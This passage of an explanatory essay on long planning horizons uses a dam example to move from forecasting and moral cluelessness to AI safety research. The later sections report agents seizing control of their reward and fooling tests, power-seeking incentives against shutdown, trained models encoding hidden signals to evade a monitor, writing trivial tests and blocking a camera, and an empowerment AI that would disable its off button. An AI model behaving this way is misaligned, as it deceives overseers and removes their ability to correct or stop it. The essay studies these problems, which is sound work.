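| 5 years | Hindcasts at many dams, and surrogates checked against five-year results | Silt forecasts were usually within 15% and beat a simple trend. Forecasts of farm income did not. |
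| 20 years | Hindcasts for older dams, and comparisons with cancelled projects | The model predicted the direction of the dam's effect on income in 14 of 20 valleys, all in the same national economy. |
| 50 years | A few hindcasts, physical limits and scenarios | If sediment continues to arrive at today's rate and nobody flushes it out, the reservoir will be 50 to 70% full. The error in the dam's total score is unknown. |

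Claims about later years are narrower and depend on more conditions. For year 50, the report can still include a claim about silt, because conservation of mass limits how much can collect. But it has no measured error rate for the total score, which also depends on laws, prices and where people choose to live.

The report can also list early observations that would count against the later claims. At 0.1% a month, silt should fill 6% of the reservoir by year 5. If a survey then found 12%, it would refute the fifty-year silt forecast 45 years early, because at that rate the reservoir would be full in year 42. A finding of 6% would support the forecast but provide no evidence about the water law of 2060.

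## If predictions fade with distance, do distant effects still bear on the choice?

The dam will keep changing the valley far beyond the years anyone can usefully forecast. It will affect who moves there, whom they marry, which children they have and how those children's descendants live. The planner can't predict any of this, but the effects may still be large.

### Effects that nobody can foresee

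In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman used this problem to argue against *consequentialism*, the view that only an action's consequences make it right or wrong. He imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman who turns out to be an ancestor of Hitler. Lenman argued that actions which affect who is born have enormous consequences over the centuries, and that nobody can tell whether these are good or bad on balance. By the same argument, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a consequentialist could hardly say whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust, because it also changed who was born later.

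The philosopher J. J. C. Smart suggested that distant effects die away like ripples on a pond. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves explains why this is implausible. Suppose a man walking home stops to help an old woman across the road. For the rest of the day, both are in slightly different places than they would have been, and they delay other people by a few seconds. If one of those people conceives a child that day, the delay will very probably change which sperm fertilises the egg. Everything that child does is then partly an effect of the man's stopping.

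The effects are also unlikely to cancel out. If an action has 10,000 later effects, each independently as likely to add one point as to subtract one, their sum will typically be around 100 points above or below zero. That could easily outweigh the good of helping one woman across a road. Greaves accepts that nobody can be much more than 50% confident that helping her has the better consequences over all time.

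She replies that the effects do cancel in *expectation*. Suppose helping the woman has a one-in-a-billion chance of leading to a dictator who does a trillion points of damage, an expected loss of 1,000 points. For every story in which helping produces the dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which the same dictator arises because the man walked on. Both options therefore have the same expected loss, and they differ only in the good of helping the woman.

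This reply needs some version of the *principle of indifference*, which gives equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no more reason to expect one than another. Lenman rejects the principle, and it is known to give different probabilities depending on how the possibilities are divided. If someone knows only that a book's cover is a single colour, the chance of red is one half when the options are "red" and "not red", but much lower when they are a list of colours. Greaves answers that this refutes only the unrestricted principle. Anyone who rejected every version would have no reason to give an unfamiliar coin a 50% chance of landing heads.

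Others defend consequentialism with weaker claims. *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) concedes that the principle has no independent defence, but argues that giving it up would mean giving up practical rationality altogether. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that no particular principle is needed, because nobody has given a good reason to change the estimate that saving a life saves one life.

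Using expectations may also avoid a puzzle about the word "consequences". Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, argues that talk of "the consequences" of each option either makes no sense or relies on a startling assumption about counterfactuals. A planner can assign probabilities to many possible histories without assuming that exactly one of them would have followed from a given option.

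### When the reasons conflict

Greaves thinks another kind of case is harder. The Against Malaria Foundation hands out insecticide-treated bednets, and charity evaluators rank it highly because of the young children it saves. But saving children also changes the size of the population, because the survivors have children and parents may have fewer babies when fewer children die. People disagree about whether a larger population would do great harm or great good. Foreign money for health care might also weaken the pressure on governments to provide it themselves.

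These side effects could be larger than the direct benefit, and the arguments about them aren't symmetrical. The reasons to think the world has too many people differ from the reasons to think it has too few, so nothing justifies treating them as equally strong. Greaves calls this *complex cluelessness*. The dam is another example, because sharing a reservoir might lead two regions to cooperate or to fight over the water.

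*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is therefore a bigger problem than she believes. Greaves also gives a reason to think the problem may be smaller. Choosing a degree or deciding whether to have children also involves strong reasons on both sides with no agreed way to weigh them, yet most people make these choices without feeling paralysed.

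### How long does a difference last?

Some distant effects have a known sign, and for those the planner needs to know how long they will last. Take an improvement worth one unit a year that has a yearly chance r of being overturned. It brings 1 unit in the first year, 1 − r in expectation in the second, and so on:

1 + (1 − r) + (1 − r)² + … = 1/r

At r = 1% the improvement is worth 100 units, and at 0.1% it is worth 1,000.

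This is the discounting formula with 1 − r in place of γ. Unlike pure time preference, r is an empirical estimate for one effect, so evidence can show that it is wrong. If governments abandon one in twenty water treaties each year, r for a treaty is about 5%. If the reservoir wipes out a fish species, r for that loss is practically zero.

Using one rate for every effect can therefore reverse a ranking. Suppose one project brings 10 points a year with an r of 10%, and another brings 1 point a year with an r of 0.1%. They are worth 100 and 1,000 points. At a common rate of 3%, they would appear to be worth 333 and 33.

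An improvement also stops making a difference once it would have happened anyway. Suppose the dam brings electricity to the valley and has a 1% chance of failing each year, and that without the dam, the national grid would have had a 4% chance of reaching the valley each year. Then r is about 5%, and the dam's electricity makes a difference for about 20 years on average, instead of the 100 years it would if the grid were never going to arrive.

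### Health care now or survival later

Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* uses this idea to test *longtermism*, the view that what people ought to do depends mainly on possible effects on the far future. The challenge is that people's ability to influence the future predictably may shrink faster than the stakes grow.

Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. Spending it on public health programmes in poor countries would save about 333 lives, or 10,000 years of healthy life. The money could instead pay for research on pandemics that might end civilization. To be cautious, Tarsney counts only the benefits of the research that come after the next thousand years.

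The chance that the research makes the difference is p. Tarsney assumes that if all of humanity worked on nothing but survival for a thousand years, it could raise its chance of surviving that period by at least 1 percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that work, so p is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. This estimate is deliberately pessimistic, because early efforts usually achieve more than later ones.

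If civilization survives the thousand years, a *nullifying event* can still erase the difference. Either a later catastrophe destroys civilization anyway, or another intelligent species would have arisen to replace it. These events occur at a rate r per year, so the difference survives to year t with probability e^(−rt). The expected value of the research is

p × ∫ (vₑ + vₛ·n(t)) · e^(−rt) dt

where vₑ is the yearly value of life on Earth, vₛ the yearly value of life around each settled star, and n(t) the number of settled stars.

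If people never leave the solar system, n(t) is zero and the formula is close to p·vₑ/r. If vₑ is 6 billion healthy years of life per year, p·vₑ is 0.00012 healthy years per year. The difference would have to last about 83 million years on average to match the 10,000 healthy years from the health programmes.

In the other version of the model, people spread through space at a tenth of the speed of light, and the average star supports 300 million of them. The table gives the value of the research in both versions, where 1 is the value of the health programmes:

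| Yearly rate of nullifying events, r | Earth only | Settling other stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.012 | 47 million |

With settlement of other stars, the research is the better choice if r is below about 0.0135% a year, or one nullifying event in 7,400 years. The value rises steeply with duration because the number of settled stars grows with the cube of time. A difference that lasts ten times as long covers ten times as many years and, on average, a thousand times as many stars, so its total value is 10,000 times as large, until settlers run out of nearby stars.

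The Earth-only result depends heavily on the pessimistic value of p. If $1 million bought a one-in-ten-billion chance of making the difference, and the solar system came to support 100 times as much value as today, the research would be the better choice at any r below 0.6% a year.

### Small chances of enormous outcomes

Nobody knows r, and as with Weitzman's uncertain discount rates, the lowest possible rate matters most. If r is equally likely to be 1% or 0.1%, the improvement is worth 550 units on average, and 500 of those come from the lower rate.

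The same thing happens on a larger scale in Tarsney's model. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that people settle the stars and, if they do, one in a thousand that r is as low as one in a million. These chances alone make the research worth 47 times as much as the health programmes.

But the research also has to change the outcome, so nearly all of that value depends on a chance of about 2 in 10²⁰. Philosophers call it *fanaticism* to let such tiny chances of enormous outcomes decide a choice. Tarsney measures how much a choice depends on them by removing the best and worst outcomes of each option until the preferred option changes. Removing outcomes with a total probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less could be enough on pessimistic assumptions, while it might take 10⁻⁸ or more on optimistic ones.

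Tarsney concludes that longtermism survives the challenge for anyone willing to maximise expected value, but on some plausible views only because of these tiny chances. A reviewer of the paper suggested that some of the most favourable scenarios might have a probability as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which would make their contribution to expected value negligible. Tarsney thinks it would be overconfident to assign a probability that low. No forecasting record could settle the dispute, since even the best records can barely test a probability of 1% over 25 years.

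### What might last for centuries?

The case for long-lasting effects often relies on *path dependence*, in which an early choice shapes later ones, and on *lock-in*, in which a choice becomes very hard to reverse. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that people can have a lasting influence on how good the future is, not only on whether humanity survives. He expects persistent path dependence to become likely soon, as control over the future grows and disruption declines. Either change would lower r. For example, dictatorships often change course when the dictator dies, but an AI-run government that copied its aims exactly wouldn't have to.

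Tarsney suspects that reforms to institutions and values have a higher r than survival does, because later generations can undo a reform or might have achieved it anyway. MacAskill thinks such reforms may be important enough to make up for this. If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century but would then achieve only 10% of what is possible, raising that 10% to 11% is worth eight times as much as raising the chance of survival to 81%.

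How much an eightfold advantage matters depends on the model. If value is proportional to 1/r, a reform keeps its advantage until its r reaches eight times that of survival. If people are settling the stars and value is proportional to 1/r⁴, the reform loses its advantage once its r is about 1.7 times that of survival.

*Existential Risk Pessimism and the Time of Perils* (2022), by the philosopher David Thorstad, questions how much is gained by preventing extinction. If every century is equally valuable and carries a 20% risk of extinction, the future is worth 4 centuries in expectation. Removing this century's risk entirely raises that to 5, a gain of one century. If the risk is 1% per century, removing it for this century raises the value from 99 centuries to 100. The gain is the same because removing a 20% risk raises the chance of survival more, but the future that follows is shorter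 in expectation.

The gain is much larger if the danger is temporary. With a 20% risk this century and 0.1% in each later one, removing this century's risk adds 200 centuries to humanity's expected future. People who consider extinction both likely and overwhelmingly important to prevent therefore need a reason to expect the risk to fall sharply. Settling space would protect people against asteroids, but Tarsney doubts it would do much against engineered diseases, and new technology may bring dangers that nobody has thought of.

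An effect can also last without staying good. If civilizations shift between good and bad governments, one might survive for a million years while the value of its survival averages out near zero. Tarsney thinks this deserves study but doubts that the good and the bad would balance so exactly.

### Choosing without a single probability

None of this tells a planner what to do when it can't settle on a probability. Greaves considers representing such uncertainty by a set of probabilities instead of one number. For the dam, suppose the planner can say only that sharing the reservoir has a 30% to 70% chance of leading to lasting cooperation between the two regions, and otherwise leads to lasting conflict. It can build the dam, build a small removable dam as a ten-year trial, or leave the river alone. With invented scores:

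| | Near-term score | Total with cooperation | Total with conflict | Expected total at 30% / 50% / 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 20 | 120 | −80 | −20 / 20 / 60 |
| Trial | −10 | 60 | −30 | −3 / 15 / 33 |
| Leave the river alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |

Each of the three options is best at some probability in the range. Under what Greaves calls the liberal criterion, an option is permissible unless another beats it at every probability, so all three are permissible. Under the restrictive criterion, an option is permissible only if no other beats it at any probability, so none is. Greaves prefers to say that it is indeterminate which options are permissible, because she thinks this best captures the discomfort of such choices. The planner still has to choose, so it needs a further rule.

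The simplest rule is *maximising expected value with a best guess*. If the best guess is 50%, building is best, with 20 points. If it is 45%, the trial wins by 10.5 points to 10. The rule always gives an answer, but the answer can depend on a difference like this one, which no evidence supports.

*Maximin* chooses the option whose worst case is least bad. Under this rule, the planner leaves the river alone whether it compares worst outcomes or lowest expected totals. This avoids a war over the dam but gives up a trial whose expected total could be as high as 33 points, because it could also be as low as −3. The rule favours inaction here only because the table assumes that leaving the river alone is safe. If the regions might also fight over an undammed river in a drought, maximin could favour building.

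The planner could instead *ignore effects whose sign is unclear*, but the result then depends on how it divides up the effects. Building scores 20 points in the near term, and its expected long-run effect lies between −40 and +40, so the planner leaves the long-run effect out. If the planner treats the trial's risk of conflict and hope of cooperation as separate effects, the trial's long-run effect has no clear sign either. The planner leaves that out too, and building wins on its near-term score. If the planner counts the trial's long-run effect as one effect, its expected value is between +7 and +43, so the planner includes it. The trial's total is then between −3 and 33, compared with 20 for building, and there is no clear winner.

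Under this rule, a small change in the estimated odds can also decide whether a long-run effect counts. If new evidence narrowed the chance of cooperation to between 49% and 90%, the planner would still ignore the long-run effect of building, because it could be anything from −2 to +80. If the range were 51% to 90%, the effect would be between +2 and +80, and the planner would count it.

A planner that tries to *keep options open* chooses the trial, since it can remove the small dam if the regions begin to quarrel. MacAskill recommends something similar for society. He thinks people know too little about the best possible future to commit to one now, and should aim for a state in which many futures remain possible and people make major decisions after careful thought.

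However, keeping options open means giving up some value, and the rule doesn't specify how much to give up. Keeping them open also helps only if the planner learns something before it has to choose. If a conflict would take forty years to develop, the ten-year trial would end with no sign of it, and the planner would face the same decision again, having lost 10 points.

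## What changes for safety when an AI plans over decades?

A rule of keeping options open leads the planner to choose the small, removable dam. The same rule gives it a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it would then have no options. Safety researchers disagree about how strong that reason is and how much it grows with the planning horizon.

### The case for a ban

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments ban developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them. Yoshua Bengio, a co-author, later proposed the Scientist AI.

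Cohen and colleagues hold that long-term planning agents in general have an incentive to deceive people and escape their control. Their main case is an agent trained by reinforcement learning to maximise its reward, which people supply and can withhold. If the agent plans over long periods far better than people do, it has a strong incentive to end their control over the reward whenever it gets the chance.

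An example with invented numbers shows how a longer horizon can make seizing control worthwhile. Suppose an agent earns 1 point a month, and each month there is a 1% chance that its operators cut off the reward for good. The agent could give up 20 points to try to seize control of the reward, which would remove that risk if it succeeded. With γ = 0.9 per month, its future reward is worth 10 points with control and 9.2 without, so even a certain success would gain less than the 20 points given up. With γ = 0.9975, its future reward is worth 400 points with control and 80 without, so even an attempt with a one-in-ten chance of success would gain 32 points on average, more than the 20 given up.

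Cohen and colleagues doubt that testing would reveal such tendencies in a capable agent. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from the Berkeley research centre where Cohen was a fellow, explains that testers may have to give an agent an opportunity to escape human control to find out whether it would. A fake opportunity is safer, but a capable agent might recognise it and behave well until a real one comes. A patient agent also loses little by waiting. Delaying a reward by a year reduces its value by 3% at γ = 0.9975, compared with 72% at γ = 0.9.

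A ban on long-term planning would need a way to measure how far ahead a system plans. An inspector could read the dam planner's γ, but for a language model there are only inconsistent estimates, and METR's time horizon doesn't measure foresight. Limits on computing power would avoid the measurement problem, but they would also restrict capable systems that don't plan far ahead.

### Discounting and power

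Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave a precise form to the idea that many different goals favour keeping options open. They define the power of a state by how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R is a reward function drawn at random, and V*(s, γ) is the largest total discounted reward an agent could collect starting from state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the present state, because the agent can no longer influence it. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

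For example, suppose an agent can either shut down for good or enter a hallway that leads to nine rooms, and can stay permanently in any one of them. Each state has a reward per step drawn at random between 0 and 1. The shutdown state has a power of 0.5, the average of a single draw, because the agent has to accept whatever reward that state has. The end of the hallway has a power of 0.9, the average of the best of nine draws.

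Shutting down is still the best choice if the shutdown state has the highest reward. But each such case gives nine others where the agent should stay on, one for each room whose reward could be swapped with that of the shutdown state. An agent that cares only about where it ends up should therefore stay on under nine in ten reward functions. Turner and colleagues' proof relies on symmetries of this kind, in which the futures available after one action contain a copy of those available after another.

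The discount factor determines how much the rooms count. At γ = 0, only the next state's reward matters, and the first step of the hallway is as likely as shutdown to have the higher one. If the hallway is k steps long, with a random reward at each step, staying on is best under a share 0.5 + 0.4γᵏ of the reward functions:

| γ per step | Hallway of 1 step | Hallway of 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
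| 0.9 | 86% | 50% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 65% |
| 0.9975 | 90% | 81% |

If each step is a month, the long hallway takes more than eight years. An agent with γ = 0.9 practically ignores options that far away, while one that discounts at 3% a year (γ = 0.9975) will usually stay on to reach them.

Patience matters less for steps the agent can undo. Turner and colleagues show that if two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty, their power differs by at most 1 − γ times the range of possible rewards, or 0.25% of that range at a discount factor of γ = 0.9975. A patient agent therefore loses almost no power by entering a pause it can end at will, but it may lose a great deal in a permanent shutdown.

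The theorem assumes a world with finitely many states and an agent that acts optimally in it. Its result that agents tend to head for larger sets of final states applies when they maximise average reward, the limit in which discounting disappears. Turner and colleagues leave the extension to trained systems for later work. "Most reward functions" means most of the possible ones, and developers don't choose among these at random. They could, for instance, reward an agent for shutting down when asked.

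Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that results like this are far from enough to predict a catastrophe. Even if power would help with many goals, it doesn't follow that many agents will pursue it, let alone until they have permanently disempowered humanity. Thorstad has many uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. He thinks advanced AI systems could have such competing values too. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave moral reasons.

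The dispute in the bank example is over whether the agent has values that restrain it. Cohen and colleagues' agent only maximises its reward, while Thorstad's has other values that hold it back. Whether training produces the first kind of agent or the second is an empirical question, and a model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how it will act after being rewarded for results.

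### Does planning further ahead give an advantage?

In 2022 the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman questioned whether an AI would gain much from planning years ahead. They pointed out that an AI with long-term goals would face people with AI systems of their own. Those systems could have purely short-term goals, such as designing a bridge or writing software that someone can soon check. To take control, the long-term AI would have to beat people and short-term AIs working together.

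Barak and Edelman argue mainly that skill brings smaller returns over longer horizons. In weather forecasting, for example, models easily beat historical averages for tomorrow but hardly at all for a day next year. If companies and countries are similarly chaotic, then as the horizon lengthens, even a vastly more intelligent planner would soon do no better than a sensible person with a few rules of thumb. Barak and Edelman therefore expected AI engineers to be much more useful than AI chief executives. They cited Swedish army tests in which people in fields such as medicine and engineering had scored higher than chief executives, who make longer-term decisions.

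They also argued that long horizons make training harder. If every step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, only 0.24% of 600-step runs reach the final reward, so a program has little to learn from. And they saw no reason why training on short-term rewards would produce long-term plans. For example, a language model trained to predict the next word doesn't write "blah" over and over to make its later words easier to predict, because training scores each prediction separately, on text that people wrote.

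Critics replied that a planner can prepare for the distant future without predicting it in detail. Money and technology accumulate, and they will probably be useful in 2060 whatever happens in between. A long-term goal can also lead to a short plan, such as breaking into computer networks within weeks. Even if AIs that plan for the long term were only slightly better at running a business, competition might lead most companies to use them.

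Other objections concerned training. Running an engineer's code usually reveals more than reading it, so developers have good reason to reward AI systems for results. But that also rewards a system for hiding its faults. If the developers discover the faults months later and train against them, this may select for systems that hide faults for longer. A system might also acquire a long-term goal by accident and behave well during training so that nobody changes it. Barak and Edelman's side answered that this would have to happen extremely consistently to defeat their argument, and that companies would have reason to fix AI systems that deceived them, since much of the harm would fall on the companies themselves.

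Later evidence on foresight is mixed. In Tetlock's study, published the following year, expertise still improved forecasts about nuclear weapons 25 years ahead, but not forecasts about borders, so more knowledge may stop helping at different points for different subjects. AI systems have no comparable record of long-range forecasts. Barak and Edelman's argument still looks sound for chaotic parts of the future, but it is much less reassuring about plans that take only weeks.

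### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Their expectation that training would stay short-term has held up less well. Developers increasingly train language models with reinforcement learning over many steps, and Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) found in *MONA* that even two steps can cause problems. They developed MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", at Google DeepMind as a training method to prevent these problems.

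Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows from it. MONA trains the agent to choose the action a in state s that maximises

r(s, a) + A(s, a)

where r is the immediate reward and A is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later. This amounts to γ = 0 with approval added to the reward. The overseer has to judge whether the action looks like a good idea, without seeing how it turns out. The agent can still learn to take steps that pay off much later, but only if the overseer expects them to.

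In one experiment, a language model rewrote invented loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each one based on the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues had built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model stopped triggering the monitor but still scored higher than it could have without using nationality. It had learned to convey nationality through its tone, by describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, it scored about as high as it could without using nationality. The result supports the worry about testing, because the monitor didn't flag the text in either case.

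In another experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then the program. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests that almost any program would pass. The model trained with MONA earned less reward, but its programs did better on separate tests. In a third experiment, an agent in a small grid world was supposed to push one box into a hole under a monitoring camera. Agents trained with a longer horizon more often learned to block the camera and push in two boxes.

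MONA reduces performance. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first thought was a blunder and later considered brilliant. An overseer wouldn't have approved the move, so an agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned it. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they think monitoring is enough.

The method also depends on how the overseer judges actions. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval in the loan task on what a fixed copy of the model did next, the hidden signalling returned. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the perfect approval used in the grid world with approval from a trained classifier. In the best run, the agent never cheated but did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% in the original data. Heath trained it for only 1,536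 steps, against about a million in the original, so the low figure may mostly reflect too little training.

For the dam, relying on approval means that the people judging the plan must make the fifty-year prediction instead of the planner. They may have no better idea of what the valley will be like in year 40. The decision to build is also a single action, and MONA doesn't protect against a single bad action that the overseer rates highly.

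### A long horizon with a different aim

Heitzig and Potham (2026) revise their earlier proposal in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. That proposal keeps the long horizon but changes what the AI maximises. Their AI tries to preserve and increase people's power, meaning their ability to reach a wide range of goals, without trying to find out which goals they have.

The calculation starts with C(h, g), the discounted probability that person h reaches goal g. It is 1 once the person has reached the goal. Before that, it is γₕ times its expected value at the next step. The rest follows from these numbers:

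- Power of one person: I(h) = log₂ Σ C(h, g)², summed over all goals g
- Power of everyone at one time: P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ·I(h)), summed over all people h
- Long-term power: L = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵣᵏ · 2^(−η·Pₖ))^ρ], summed over all future steps k

Someone who can be sure of reaching whichever of four goals they choose has log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Squaring the probabilities favours reliable choices. A choice between two certain outcomes counts as 1 bit, but a choice between two coin tosses, with four different possible results, counts as log₂(4 × (½)²) = 0 bits.

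The parameter ξ protects people who have little power. At ξ = 1, no gain to one other person who also has 1 bit of power can justify taking away someone's last choice between two options, but gains to two such people can. To rule out a dam that takes a farmer's last real choice and benefits 1,000 such people downstream, ξ would have to be about 10. Raising η gives more weight to periods of low power, and raising ρ gives more weight to uncertainty.

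The human discount factor, γₕ, determines how much a goal counts if it takes a person a long time to reach. Because of the squaring, a goal that is certain but ten years away counts 55% as much as an immediate one at γₕ = 0.9975 per month, and only 9% at γₕ = 0.99. The AI's discount factor, γᵣ, determines how much people's power at later dates counts. With a high γₕ and a low γᵣ, the AI would protect a farmer's chance of completing a thirty-year plan that she starts today, but would give little weight to whether anyone could start such a plan in 2060.

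The AI also maximises L only softly. It picks actions at random, with odds that multiply by 2^β for every bit of long-term power an action appears to add. In a small test of the first version, Heitzig and Potham set β to 5, so an action that looks 1 bit better than the alternative has odds of 32 to 1. They intend this partly as a hedge against errors in the world model, but it works only for small errors. If a harmful plan wrongly looks 3 bits better, the odds in its favour are 32,768 to 1. Even with a perfect model, the AI would pick an option that is 1 bit worse about 3% of the time, including when the choice is irreversible, as with the dam.

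In that test, a simulated person stood behind a locked door in a small grid world. The robot didn't know where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The objective can therefore produce helpful behaviour, but the grid world was far simpler than a valley.

Heitzig and Potham also find that the AI would usually disable a button that destroys it, because people would permanently lose its help. It would usually let them pause it, unless it expected them to do so too often or they depended on it too much. Cohen and colleagues warn of much the same resistance to human control, though this AI is designed to empower people. Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether this is a fault, since the AI resists only when doing so increases human power as measured by L. But the AI estimates L from its world model, and people may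 want to switch it off because that model is wrong.

### When the world model is wrong

Heitzig and Potham warn that the training of the world model, its level of detail and the choice of goals could all lead to "convenient" but inaccurate models and to wishful thinking. They are most concerned about the model of human behaviour. If the dam planner's model assumes that displaced farmers easily find other work, it will predict that flooding their land barely reduces their power. Searching for the plan with the highest L would then lead to model exploitation, favouring plans that leave people with less power than the model predicts.

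MONA reduces one route to this problem, because training doesn't reward the agent for long plans that succeed only by exploiting an error. Its results depend instead on what the overseers believe. Suppose the question is whether a dam needs expensive low outlets for flushing out silt:

| Who knows about the silt? | MONA | Heitzig and Potham's objective |
|---|---|---|
| Only the overseers | Approval teaches the AI to include the outlets | The AI probably leaves them out |
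| Only the AI's world model | Approval teaches the AI to leave them out | The AI probably includes them |
| Neither | The AI leaves them out | The AI leaves them out |

The two designs also differ in what happens when people discover a mistake. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent has no incentive to control its later rewards under MONA's objective. That objective therefore gives the agent no reason to resist if operators find in year 5 that silt is collecting twice as fast as expected and decide to replace the agent. Other parts of its training could still lead it to resist.

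An AI with Heitzig and Potham's objective could use the same survey to correct its world model and change how it runs the sluices. But if the operators decide to replace the AI because of the survey, they may find that it disabled the button years earlier, when its model still predicted a clear reservoir. Under either design, the wall would already have been built without the outlets.
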